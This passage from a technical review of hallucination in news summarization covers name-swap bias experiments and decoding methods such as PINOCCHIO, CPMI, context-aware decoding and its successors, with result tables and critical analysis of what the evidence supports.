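The summaries also became slightly less fluent, with the average rating on XSum falling from 4.79 to 4.65. For example, one article was about a teenager who fell ill after swallowing tablets that police had called "as yet unidentified". BART wrote that police had called them "potentially lethal" ecstasy. PINOCCHIO restored "unidentified", but in a clumsy sentence about a "17-year-old teenager" charged after "a teenager" was treated. On the articles that PINOCCHIO did summarize, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.442 to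 0.431. King and colleagues attribute the drop to PINOCCHIO steering away from XSum's patterns, which raise ROUGE scores even when the details are wrong.

PINOCCHIO brought BART's phrase frequencies closer to the human ones, with the slope for three-word phrases moving from −2.06 to −2.38. This fits the idea that unsupported common phrases had caused part of the excess. The evidence is weak because PINOCCHIO blocks words and skips a quarter of the articles, which could change the frequencies for other reasons.

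The method also depends heavily on its settings. King and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at about twenty examples from each dataset. In preliminary experiments, the settings that worked for BART did not work for PEGASUS without changes.

Later methods judge whole summaries instead of single words. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) describes a method that completes each partial summary, then reranks the partial summaries by whether the source entails the completed versions. Wan and colleagues tried a similar lookahead with BART, scoring each candidate word by how faithful the finished summary would be. The share of XSum summaries without a factual error rose from 43.5% to 56.5%, and raters found the summaries more informative. ROUGE-L fell from 37.1 to 35.3 on the full test set, and each summary took about three seconds to produce.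 These percentages aren't comparable with PINOCCHIO's, because the articles and rating scales differ.

Wan and colleagues also found that ordinary beam search often produced a more faithful summary but ranked it below a less faithful one, because it ranks summaries by probability rather than faithfulness.

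## Nationality and gender guessed from a person's name

BART gave the footballer Brian Graham the first name "Scott" when the source left out his first name. A person's name can also lead BART to contradict what the source states. *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short article about Jung Lee, a "well-known French writer" born in Paris. BART's summary was "Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers."

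The article never mentions South Korea, so BART probably guessed the nationality from Lee's name. But the article does mention Lee's interest in Confucian culture, which could have led BART to the same guess. To isolate the effect of the name, Ladhak and colleagues changed people's names and left the rest of the text alone.

### Swapping names in biographies

They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people of fifteen nationalities, each giving the person's full name and nationality. They replaced the name throughout with that of a person from another country, then ran the altered paragraphs through BART and PEGASUS, both fine-tuned on XSum. They used a random sample of 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries.

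One biography describes Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who won the French 100-metre title five times. After the researchers changed the name to Naoki Tsukahara, BART generated a summary stating that the athlete was "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The biography doesn't mention Tokyo or either parent.

Ladhak and colleagues count a summary as a hallucination if it gives the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. The hallucination rate is the percentage of all summaries that do this. The measure is narrow, so a summary would not count if BART described someone with a Cuban name as Spanish or left nationality out.

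| Origin of the new name | BART (%) | PEGASUS (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | 27.10 | 4.57 |
| Europe | 13.08 | 1.37 |
| Africa | 3.66 | 1.60 |
| The Americas | 2.83 | 0.62 |

PEGASUS probably made fewer of these errors because it copies more from the source. Its copied passages averaged about 8.5 tokens, compared with 2 for BART, and a summary that copies "a former athlete from France" gets the country right. Even so, Asian names caused the most errors in both models.

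Error rates differ widely between countries on the same continent. BART's published rates, averaged for each country, are 35% for Korean names and 33% for Japanese and Vietnamese ones, but only 16% for Chinese names, slightly less than for French names (18%). Cuban and Tanzanian names almost never produced the error. The rest of the biography also affects the rate. European names caused errors in 21% of summaries of Asian and African biographies, but in only 6% of summaries of American and European ones.

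The relevant frequency is how often a nationality accompanies a particular kind of name. A preference for the most common nationality in the training text would not easily explain why BART writes "Vietnamese" in a third of the summaries with Vietnamese names. Suppose a Vietnamese surname appears beside a nationality 1,000 times in the training text, and 900 of those are "Vietnamese". An English surname appears beside one 100,000 times, and 40,000 of those are "American". "American" is far more common overall, but the Vietnamese surname is the stronger clue to nationality, at 90% to 40%. As with the invented fire reports, a count over the whole training set would miss the association.

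### What the models associate with a name

Ladhak and colleagues then tested whether the associations existed before fine-tuning. They gave the pretrained models sentences of the form "Naoki Tsukahara is a citizen of" and compared the scores for each possible country. They counted an answer as correct if the person's real country scored highest.

Pretrained BART guessed the correct country for 71% of Asian names, 55% of European names, 35% of African names and 14% of names from the Americas. PEGASUS was less accurate for every region, but it also did best on Asian names, at 44%. Across the fifteen countries, the rank correlation between this accuracy and the hallucination rate was about 0.8 for both models. So the more reliably a pretrained model guessed a person's country from their name, the more often the fine-tuned summarizer wrote that country in place of the one in the text.

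BART's accuracies match its hallucination rates less closely within Asia, although Ladhak and colleagues write that the two "line up perfectly". BART was right for 92% of Vietnamese names, 89% of Japanese, 82% of Korean and 76% of Chinese names. Korean names had the highest hallucination rate of the four but only the third-highest accuracy. All four accuracies are above the Asian average of 71%, so that average must include a country missing from the breakdown.

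Tsukahara is Japanese, so a correct answer is not in itself a bias. The names belong to real people with Wikipedia pages, so the test measures both what a model has learned about a kind of name and what it has learned about the person.

### Recalling the person or recognizing the name

BART's pretraining text probably included Wikipedia, so BART could have memorized Tsukahara's biography. Ladhak and colleagues doubt this explanation because all the names came from Wikipedia, so memorization should have produced high rates for every nationality. To check further, they repeated the swaps for five nationalities, using names from a source other than Wikipedia. The table shows BART's published rates, averaged over biographies of the thirteen other nationalities.

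| Origin of the new name | Wikipedia names (%) | Other names (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 12 | 4 |
| France | 18 | 3 |
| Japan | 33 | 19 |
| China | 16 | 27 |
| Vietnam | 33 | 33 |

Asian names still caused many more errors than European ones, and memorized biographies don't easily explain the difference. But the error rates for German and French names fell sharply. BART may have recognized some of these people from Wikipedia, or the second list may contain less typical names.

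The Vietnamese figures are suspicious because they are identical to the last published digit in both experiments, for all thirteen kinds of biography. New names would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so the Japanese and Chinese results are better evidence.

### Fewer errors from different training

Fine-tuning BART on other news data reduced the errors. The plotted rate for any country was at most about 2% with CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries stay close to their articles, and at most about 6% with a dataset of New York Times articles. The correlation with the pretrained model's accuracy remained, at 0.91 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.94 for the New York Times.

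How BART was fine-tuned also mattered. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model, while adapter tuning changes only small sets of new parameters inserted into it. Using XSum, Ladhak and colleagues compared both methods with a third that trains only the model's last layer.

| Method | Americas (%) | Europe (%) | Asia (%) | Africa (%) | All (%) | Average copied passage (tokens) | ROUGE-L |
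| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All parameters | 2.83 | 13.08 | 27.10 | 3.66 | 12.87 | 2.05 | 36.38 |
| Adapters | 2.06 | 8.14 | 12.76 | 1.37 | 6.71 | 1.72 | 35.11 |
| Last layer only | 0.71 | 3.04 | 11.58 | 1.03 | 4.55 | 4.67 | 32.63 |

Training only the last layer made BART copy more than twice as much, which could explain the drop in errors. With adapters, BART copied slightly less than before and still made about half as many errors, so increased copying doesn't explain that drop.

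This result seems surprising at first because, if the associations come from pretraining, leaving the pretrained parameters alone should preserve them. One plausible explanation is that full fine-tuning on XSum more thoroughly teaches BART to add details the article doesn't support, while pretraining determines which nationality it adds. The study did not test this explanation.

Whichever of these choices was made, Asian names had the highest error rate and European names the second highest, but the ratio between them varied. The Asian rate was about twice the European rate with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.6 times with adapters and 3.8 times when only the last layer was fine-tuned. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that these choices change the number of errors but not their distribution across nationalities, which is true of the order of these two groups but not of the proportions.

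Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, repeated the name swaps with a BART model they had fine-tuned on XSum themselves. Its overall rate was 5.6%, less than half the earlier figure, so a rate for "BART" means little without details of how the model was trained. Asian names again had the highest rate, at 13.4%, followed by European names at 7.6%. The other two groups were below 1%. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions for many tasks, had an overall rate of 0.8%, and 2.4% for Asian names. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the instruction training helped, but Flan-T5 may also copy more from the source text.

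At each step of fine-tuning, their own remedy slightly alters the model's internal representation of the article in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to produce the same reference summary. This is meant to make the summarizer less sensitive to small changes in the input, such as a new name. BART's overall rate fell from 5.6% to 1.8%, and its rate for Asian names fell to 4.4%, but its ROUGE-1 score on XSum also fell, from 43.5 to 40.0. Flan-T5's results hardly changed.

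### Invented people in news summaries

A first name usually suggests a gender as well. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) tested whether this affects news summaries. Real articles make a poor test because they are already unbalanced. In XSum's articles, 74% of gendered words such as "he" and "mother" are male, and articles with mostly male words are more often about sport. A summarizer could therefore mention more men just by treating sport differently from other subjects.

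Steen and Markert took 683 articles from the Wall Street Journal and the Chinese news agency Xinhua and made 20 versions of each, 13,660 in total. They kept the surnames but changed first names, pronouns and titles so that half the people in each version were men and half were women. They tested BART and PEGASUS, each fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum, and three sizes of Llama-2 chat.

The study found no clear gender bias in which people from the article the summaries mentioned. Its measure divides the higher odds of a mention by the lower odds and subtracts 1, so equal treatment scores 0. All seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04. The measure can detect bias, because the score for the middle-sized Llama-2 rose to 0.71 when the prompt asked it to focus on women.

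The results were different for people who were not in the article. The table shows the share of people named in the summaries that the researchers' software classed as invented, and the gender of those invented people where the software could classify it.

| Model | Invented (% of people named) | Men | Women | Men (% of classified) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART, XSum | 51.3 | 1,465 | 212 | 87 |
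| PEGASUS, XSum | 33.7 | 662 | 153 | 81 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 4.7 | 238 | 29 | 89 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 3.3 | 170 | 24 | 88 |
| Llama-2 7B | 3.0 | 290 | 32 | 90 |
| Llama-2 13B | 3.0 | 545 | 35 | 94 |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.2 | 259 | 26 | 91 |

The figures in the first column are probably too high. In a hand check, 13 of 40 people the software had marked as invented were in the article, though an extra filter in the main experiment should have removed some of these mistakes. The gender figures are more reliable, since only two of the 13 had a recognizable gender.

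#### Who the invented people are

Nine names account for 72% of the men that BART hallucinated after training on XSum, and most belong to politicians from the period of the original articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Helmut Kohl. The models often restored the original name of someone whose first name the researchers had changed, or added a first name where the article had only a surname. News of that period was mostly about men, so the restored names are mostly male. The male skew therefore does not show that the models default to men's names without information about a person.

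A strong male skew remained in every model when Steen and Markert reran the test with new surnames, so it doesn't seem to depend only on the original surnames revealing who these people were. The skew fell noticeably only for Llama-2 13B, from about 94% male to 82%. The other facts in an article about a Soviet leader may be enough to suggest Gorbachev.

"George W. Bush" looks like a frequency error. BART wrote that name 315 times and "George H. W. Bush" only 25 times. The list also includes Gorbachev and James Baker, which suggests that many of the articles date from around 1989, when the elder Bush was president. If so, BART often replaced the father's name with the son's, which was probably more common in its training text. Because each article has 20 versions, the 315 cases could come from as few as 16 articles.

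The models also added journalists. BART most often added Farai Sevenzo, the columnist from XSum's "letters from African journalists", with 352 mentions. BART and PEGASUS both used a version of the "letters" opening, as they had in the tests by Salkar and colleagues. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail credited articles to CNN contributors such as Bob Greene and David Frum. These cases are more clearly linked to frequency than the politicians are, because at least the "letters" opening is common in the fine-tuning summaries. They are also worse errors, because they credit real people with writing they did not do.

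Llama-2 did not do this. Steen and Markert checked its invented names by hand and found that most belonged to people connected with the period of the articles. The prompts may have encouraged such names, because they described each text as "old" to stop the smallest model from refusing to summarize it.

BART also sometimes added "first woman" or "first female" to its summaries. In versions of the articles where everyone had the same gender, its XSum summaries contained "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" once and "first male" never. One summary called Melissa Levin the "first female executive" of a company, which the article does not support. The error was rare, with 23 cases in nearly 7,000 summaries of articles about women. BART could have learned it from news reports, which often mention when a woman is the first to hold a post.

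### Repeats on newer models

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) ran the gender test on eight later models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The gender bias in whom the models mentioned was again small, at 0.007 to 0.088. Among invented people, the gender split differed from an even one by 0.26 to 0.50, where 0.50 means that everyone with a recognizable gender had the same one.

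Claude 4 had the highest score, and Mekky and colleagues conclude that it "struggles with hallucination". The score doesn't support that conclusion, because a model that invented only two people in the whole test, both men, would also score 0.50. Without the number of invented people, readers can't tell whether the problem has grown or nearly disappeared.

Newer models do associate names with countries. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) had a language model list famous people with the same or a similar name and take a vote on their nationalities. This picked the correct nationality out of 99 in 82% of cases. But a model can associate a name with Japan and still report that its owner is French when the source says so. Unlike Inoshita's test, the name-swap test measures whether it does.

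Evidence from question answering suggests that wrong names need not be the most common ones. In a test described in *NameBERT* (2026), GPT-4o correctly answered only 34% of 1,041 questions whose answers are people's names, but the origins of its wrong answers were distributed much like those of the correct answers. If it had usually replaced the names it got wrong with common English ones, English names should have been overrepresented among its errors. However, similar totals can hide errors that cancel out, and unlike a summarizer, GPT-4o had no source text to contradict.

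### Counting names in training data

Neither Ladhak and colleagues nor Steen and Markert counted how often names appear with nationalities or genders in the models' training text. Instead, they inferred what the models had learned by observing their behavior. Because only the name changes in the name-swap experiment, it is strong evidence that the name causes the error, but much weaker evidence that frequency in the training text created the association.

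Ladhak and colleagues suggest three other possible sources. Pretraining text may stereotype Asian people by treating nationality as essential to who they are. Some languages, such as Korean and Vietnamese, belong mainly to one country, whereas Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania, so a Swahili name reveals less about a person's country. Finally, some names may have more recognizable spellings. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) combines frequency with distinctiveness, arguing that models learn the associations because training text places full names beside national and ethnic labels, and that they should do best with names distinctive to one group.

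A model's vocabulary gives indirect evidence of how common a name is, since common names are more likely to have their own token instead of being split into pieces. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) reports that 50% of male names and 26% of female names had their own token in at least one of twelve vocabularies. But differences between groups remained after the researchers adjusted for how common and how long the names were, so a token is not a reliable substitute for a frequency count. It also doesn't show which words appear near the name.

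Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, counted associations in pretraining data, though for food and clothing instead of names. They asked OLMo-7B what a neighbor from each of 110 cultures would probably eat or wear, then searched the model's pretraining data for the items it named. For each item, they calculated what share of the documents mentioning it also linked it closely to a given culture. They classed the item as a memorized association if that share was unusually high for the culture compared with the others. 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothing met this criterion.

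OLMo also produced very common items, such as "t-shirt", for more than half of the cultures, and it sometimes gave one culture's item to another, such as giving a Korean neighbor a kimono. Li and colleagues found that the more often a common item appeared in the training data, the more cultures OLMo produced it for. Items from frequently mentioned cultures were also more likely to appear in answers about other cultures.

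The same method would work for names in an open model's training data. If Vietnamese names appear beside "Vietnam" in a much larger share of their documents than Tanzanian names do beside "Tanzania", frequency could explain the difference in hallucination rates. If the shares are similar, spelling or stereotypes would be more likely explanations. Confirming the cause in either case would require retraining a model with altered frequencies.

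## Falling back on common words when the model is uncertain

A person's name can make BART assign a high probability to the wrong nationality. Van der Poel and colleagues instead studied cases where many next words are plausible and the model assigns none a high probability. They hypothesize that a summarizer then defaults to words with high marginal probability, which are likely regardless of the article's content. Studies of other language tasks had already found that models give frequent words too much probability when the input is unlike most of their training data.

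If models hallucinate because they fall back on common words when uncertain, hallucinations should begin where the model is uncertain, and the hallucinated words should be common ones. Van der Poel and colleagues tested the first prediction but did not measure how common the words were.

### Entropy at the start of a hallucination

Annotators working for Maynez and colleagues had marked the unsupported words in 500 XSum reference summaries. Two models, BART and a smaller Transformer without pretraining, predicted each word of these summaries from the article and the preceding words. The table shows the average conditional entropy of the predictions.

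| Word in the reference summary | BART | Smaller Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported by the article | 2.390 | 3.689 |
| First word of a hallucination | 3.115 | 4.197 |
| Later word of a hallucination | 2.449 | 3.741 |

The last row comes from the paper's appendix, where the headings for the two models are swapped.

A model that splits its probability equally among $n$ words has an entropy of $\ln n$. BART's entropy was equivalent to an equal split among 11 words where the article supported the reference, and among 23 where a hallucination began. BART was almost as certain about later words in a hallucination as about supported ones.

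But journalists wrote the words in this test, not BART. When a journalist adds a detail that is missing from the article, BART has little to predict it from, so high entropy is unsurprising and doesn't show that BART itself would have hallucinated there. The comparison also favors the hypothesis, because the first word of a name or phrase is usually the hardest to predict, and the average for supported words includes many easy later words. Using only the first words of supported phrases would be fairer.

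High entropy doesn't show that the chosen word was frequent, either. A model may be equally unsure among twenty rare surnames.

### Subtracting the marginal probability

To discourage common words, van der Poel and colleagues adapted the penalty that Li and colleagues had used against "I don't know" in dialogue. It is based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the probability of a source $x$ and a summary $y$ occurring together with what it would be if they were unrelated:

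$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Since $p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$, the $p(x)$ cancels, leaving $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$. Each of these is a sum over the words of the summary, so a single word contributes

$$\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

A word scores well if the article makes it much more probable than it would otherwise be. Used alone, this measure favors rare words too strongly. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand scores 6.9, while one whose probability rises from 1% to 90% scores only 4.5.

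Van der Poel and colleagues therefore subtract only a fraction $\lambda$ of the second term, and only when the entropy $H$ reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}\{H \ge \tau\} \cdot \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

$\mathbb{1}\{H \ge \tau\}$ equals 1 when $H \ge \tau$ and 0 otherwise. They call the method conditional PMI decoding, or CPMI. The marginal probabilities come from a separate language model. They trained it on XSum's articles as well as its summaries because the summaries alone did not provide enough text.

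Suppose a common word has a probability of 0.30 with the article and 0.20 without it, while a more specific word has 0.25 and 0.001. Ordinary search prefers the common word. If the penalty is active and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the scores are:

- common word: $\ln 0.30 - 0.1 \ln 0.20 = -1.043$
- specific word: $\ln 0.25 - 0.1 \ln 0.001 = -0.695$

The specific word now wins. Subtracting a negative number raises both scores, but it raises the rarer word's score more.

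The threshold for BART was about 3.60, above the average entropy at the start of a hallucination (3.115). In the example, the entropy would reach 3.60 only if the remaining 45% of the probability were spread over at least 280 other words. The penalty would also miss the error in Brian Graham's position, where the made-up probabilities had an entropy of only 1.49. For the smaller Transformer, the threshold was 3.56, below even the average entropy for supported words, so the penalty must often have applied where nothing was wrong.

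### What the penalty changed

| Score | BART | BART with CPMI | Transformer | Transformer with CPMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTScore | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| FactCC | 0.232 | 0.227 | 0.221 | 0.193 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.252 | 0.249 |

FACTScore and FactCC are automatic measures of how well the article supports a summary, where higher is better, and they give conflicting results on whether CPMI helped. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its underlying model was trained for XSum, while FactCC's was trained for CNN/DailyMail. But the smaller Transformer also gets a higher FACTScore than BART, which is surprising because the pretrained system was the most faithful in Maynez and colleagues' evaluation. No people rated the summaries, so it isn't clear that CPMI reduced hallucination.

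The researchers checked how CPMI changed the scores of words in the 500 annotated summaries. With BART, the average score fell by 0.07 for both supported and hallucinated words. Only the first words of hallucinations fell further, by 0.13, a difference of about two standard errors. The formula alone can only raise scores, so these falls presumably reflect some later rescaling. In the smaller Transformer, supported words fell by 0.35 and first hallucinated words by 0.55. Even these modest results are partly due to tuning, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ and $\tau$ using the same 500 summaries, and one of their aims was to make the first hallucinated words less probable.

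The published example shows both a success and a failure of CPMI. In the source story, a drunk driver hit and killed an off-duty police community support officer on a motorbike. By penalizing common words, CPMI led BART to replace "a man" with "a drink-driver", which is more specific and correct. The smaller Transformer had originally written that a driver was jailed for causing a man's death. CPMI made its summary more unusual but less accurate by changing this to a driver who "crashed into a car which killed a couple".

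### Hallucinations that start with improbable words

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, used Flan-T5 to compute the probability of each word in summaries by the older systems that Maynez and colleagues had tested. The first word of a hallucination had an average probability of 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for words that were not hallucinated. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis, since one might expect hallucinations to begin with probable words if models fall back on common ones.

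The two results are compatible. When a model spreads its probability over many words, the common word can be its first choice and still have a low probability. Van der Poel and colleagues' data show the same pattern. BART's average log-probability was −3.48 (a probability of about 0.03) for the first word of a hallucination and −2.15 (about 0.12) for supported words.

Testing for frequency bias requires checking whether the hallucinated word has a higher marginal probability than the alternatives at the same point, which neither study did. Both also scored text that another writer or system had produced, so some words may have had low probabilities only because the scoring model would have written something else. The closest evidence is Cao and colleagues' check of names and numbers, which counts against the hypothesis for that kind of detail.

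#### Going back instead of choosing another word

Liu and colleagues think some hallucinations begin before the first false word. In their example, a short text about living with a dog never mentions a place. Once a summary begins "I live in", the model has to name a place, and the text doesn't support any. A penalty on common words would only replace a famous city with a less famous one.

CoBa rejects a word if its probability is below a threshold (0.2 for Flan-T5) and tries another. If no word passes, it deletes the previous word and continues from there, so "I live in" can become "I live with my dog". PINOCCHIO works similarly, although CoBa's researchers learned of it only after finishing their study. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that adjusting the probabilities after a wrong name may produce a fluent sentence about the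 wrong person, whereas going back can change the name.

On XSum, CoBa raised Flan-T5's AlignScore, another automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary, from 0.723 to 0.752. A version that also rejects words too different in meaning from everything in the article reached 0.791. That version removed "United" from "Scunthorpe United", which is the club's real name but does not appear in the article. The researchers had put the journalists' opening sentences back into these articles, which made them easier to summarize than the usual XSum ones.

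Like PINOCCHIO's confidence check, CoBa's probability check can pass a common guess, such as "midfielder" at 0.35.

### Words that are common for the topic

CPMI penalizes words that are common across all kinds of news, but the invented arrests in the fire summaries are a detail common mainly in reports of fires. An article about a fire makes "arrested" more probable than it is in general, even if the article mentions no arrest, so CPMI can score the word as if the article supported it.

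*Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each word's probability with its probability for the topic. In one example, the article says many Scottish businesses will have a successful 2017. With CPMI, the summary said that the Scottish Chambers of Commerce had "issued a warning" about the economy, probably because warnings are common in economic news. With the new method, it said that the organization expected a "successful" year.

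Their score is

$$\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, x_{\text{dom}}) - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}\{H > \tau\} \cdot \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{dom}})$$

where $x_{\text{dom}}$ is a short description of the topic, made up of three keywords from the article and the phrase "that is to say". Suppose "arrested" has a marginal probability of 0.01 in news as a whole and 0.30 in reports of fires. With $\lambda = 0.1$, CPMI adds 0.46 to its score, but the topic version adds only 0.12. "Arrested" therefore loses ground to words that are rare in reports of fires.

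The measured improvement on XSum was small. On a 100-point scale, BART's AlignScore was 60.02 with ordinary beam search, 60.09 with CPMI and 60.78 with the topic version. Chae and colleagues call the gains "relatively modest", and ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 35.90 to 35.81. AlignScore also rewards copying. When the researchers used a random sentence from each article as its summary, the score was 97.64.

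They also tested whether it mattered to apply the penalty only when the model was uncertain. Without this entropy condition, the topic version scored 60.57 instead of 60.78. With ordinary marginal probabilities, the scores were 60.06 without the condition and 60.09 with it. Uncertainty is central to van der Poel and colleagues' hypothesis, so one would expect the condition to make a bigger difference.

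Chae and colleagues also looked for errors in 500 summaries by hand and found them in 232. In 120 of these, the keywords did not represent the topic well. Another 57 had the right topic but contained errors in names, numbers or statistics. The remaining 55 had other errors. Some of these summaries were vague because the penalty had pushed the model away from the normal terms for the topic. The true number of errors may be higher, since the researchers checked only summaries with an AlignScore of 50 or less.

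### Context-aware decoding

Large language models can summarize without fine-tuning, and the same subtraction works with them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a version called context-aware decoding, or CAD. The model predicts the next word twice, once with the article and the instruction to summarize it, and once with the instruction alone. Both predictions also use the summary so far. CAD then ranks words by

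$$(1+\alpha)\log p(y_t \mid \text{article}, \text{instruction}, y_{<t}) - \alpha \log p(y_t \mid \text{instruction}, y_{<t})$$

Context-aware decoding (CAD) was designed mainly to address outdated knowledge. For example, LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, answered that Argentina had won two World Cups even when the prompt listed three. But CAD also applies to common phrases, because it subtracts everything the model would predict without the article.

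For summaries, Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and applied the contrast to every word. Dividing the formula by 1.5 gives $\lambda = 1/3$ without changing the ranking, compared with the 0.13 that van der Poel and colleagues used for their smaller Transformer. In the earlier example, the specific word becomes almost eleven times as probable as the common one. However, CAD can also promote an irrelevant word. If a third word's probability rises from 0.00001 without the article to 0.02 with it, CAD ranks it above the common word, which has a probability of 0.30.

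CAD also has no effect when the article has no bearing on the choice. If "midfielder" and "striker" each have the same probability with and without the article, the formula reduces to the original log-probability for any value of $\alpha$. CPMI also leaves the order of the positions unchanged. Either method can still help if the article makes another continuation more likely, such as one that omits the position. But if the model does state a position, neither method can stop it from choosing the most common one, which is the error that King and colleagues' account of missing details predicts.

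#### Gains over sampling, losses against greedy decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD) improved every automatic score for all eight models that Shi and colleagues tested on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On XSum, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 47.7 to 66.4 on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, and from 18.7 to 22.0 on ROUGE-L. In one example, an article reported the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally. Without CAD, the summary called him "Pat Lally" and added "aged 82". With CAD, it left out the age and mentioned two television series from the article.

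Context-aware decoding (CAD) was compared with nucleus sampling, which Wan and colleagues found makes more errors than greedy decoding when used with BART. Liu and colleagues tested CAD with both methods, using Flan-T5 on XSum. CAD raised AlignScore from 0.545 to 0.621 with sampling but lowered it from 0.723 to 0.694 with greedy decoding. FactCC scores fell with both methods. Much of CAD's benefit may therefore come from undoing the randomness of sampling rather than from reducing the model's reliance on what it learned in training.

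### Adjusting the strength of the contrast

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) argue in *AdaCAD* that CAD overcorrects when the source agrees with what the model learned in training. Their method replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the source. This is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no words in common, so the contrast becomes stronger as they diverge.

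For summaries, they found that the divergence was low at the beginning, perhaps because models tend to start with generic text. The contrast would then be weakest where a stock opening such as "In our series of letters" appears. They therefore set a minimum contrast strength of 0.3 for longer texts.

In one of their examples, the model had to summarize only the 2016 budget discussion from a council meeting. With greedy decoding, it correctly reported that the council had received a budget report, then added a description of the report's contents and the end date of the financial year. With CAD, it copied a line from the transcript and continued it with an invented speech by the city manager. With AdaCAD, it gave only the supported statement that the council had received a budget report.

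The table shows AlignScores out of 100 for two Llama 3 models. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter model come from Wang and colleagues and from *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025). Those for the 8-billion-parameter model come from *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026).

| Method | CNN/DailyMail, 70B | XSum, 70B | CNN/DailyMail, 8B | XSum, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 91.44 | 85.28 | 91.48 | 77.65 |
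| CAD | 91.01 | 84.34 | 76.91 | 67.00 |
| AdaCAD | 94.97 | 85.81 | 91.87 | 82.02 |
| CoCoA | 95.70 | 87.94 | not tested | not tested |
| CoRect | not tested | not tested | 92.88 | 83.30 |

CAD did worse than greedy decoding in all four comparisons, and much worse with the smaller model. AdaCAD did better in all four, though by only about half a point in two of them. It helped more on TofuEval, a dataset of dialogue summaries on requested topics, where the larger model's score rose from 76.66 to 85.07.

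#### Blending instead of subtracting

Although CoCoA has the highest scores for the larger model, it doesn't subtract the prediction without the source. It blends the two predictions:

$$q(y_t) \propto p_{\text{with}}(y_t)^{\lambda_t}\; p_{\text{without}}(y_t)^{1-\lambda_t}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le 1$$

When $\lambda_t$ is 1, the model uses the source as usual. Lower values give more weight to what the model would have written without the source, so CoCoA should, if anything, favor common words. Because CoCoA succeeds anyway, it is hard to treat higher AlignScores as evidence that penalizing common words reduces hallucination.

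How CoCoA sets $\lambda_t$ is also somewhat unclear. Khandelwal and colleagues say that the weight on the source should rise when the two predictions conflict, but in their published formula it falls. The scores may come from code that differs from the formula.

Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, go further and usually choose either the prediction made with the source or the one made without it. Their method uses the prediction without the source if it is decisive and the two agree. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the source if that is decisive, and falls back on CoCoA if it is not. In question-answering tests, it needed the fallback for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing the fallback made little difference. The method also had the best AlignScore on TofuEval with all three open models tested. So most of the benefit may come from deciding when to use the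 source rather than from contrasting the two predictions.

These adaptive methods address conflicts between a source and a model's knowledge. When the source leaves out a detail, as in the football reports, there may be no conflict, and AdaCAD would apply only a weak contrast. None of these studies counted stock phrases before and after the change, so they don't show whether such phrases became less common.

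The methods also need the model's full next-word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Tao and Agrawal, for example, could not run their method on GPT-5.2.

### Contrast inside the model and between parts of the prompt

CoRect uses the contrast to change the model's internal calculations. Ma and colleagues examined 500 questions whose source text conflicted with the model's knowledge. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer, but the model gave a different one. At each step, CoRect picks a word that the source makes more likely and that the model is attending to in the source. It then cancels the contributions of layers that lower this word's score. CoRect's AlignScores are about one point above AdaCAD's on both news datasets.

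*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to words that appear in the source instead of subtracting anything. On 500 XSum articles, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 66.85 on FactKB with one version of this method and 45.77 with CAD, though its ROUGE-L was slightly lower than with CAD (12.59 against 12.92). The bonus makes a stock phrase less likely to enter a summary if its words are not in the article, but a model can still combine the article's words into a false statement.

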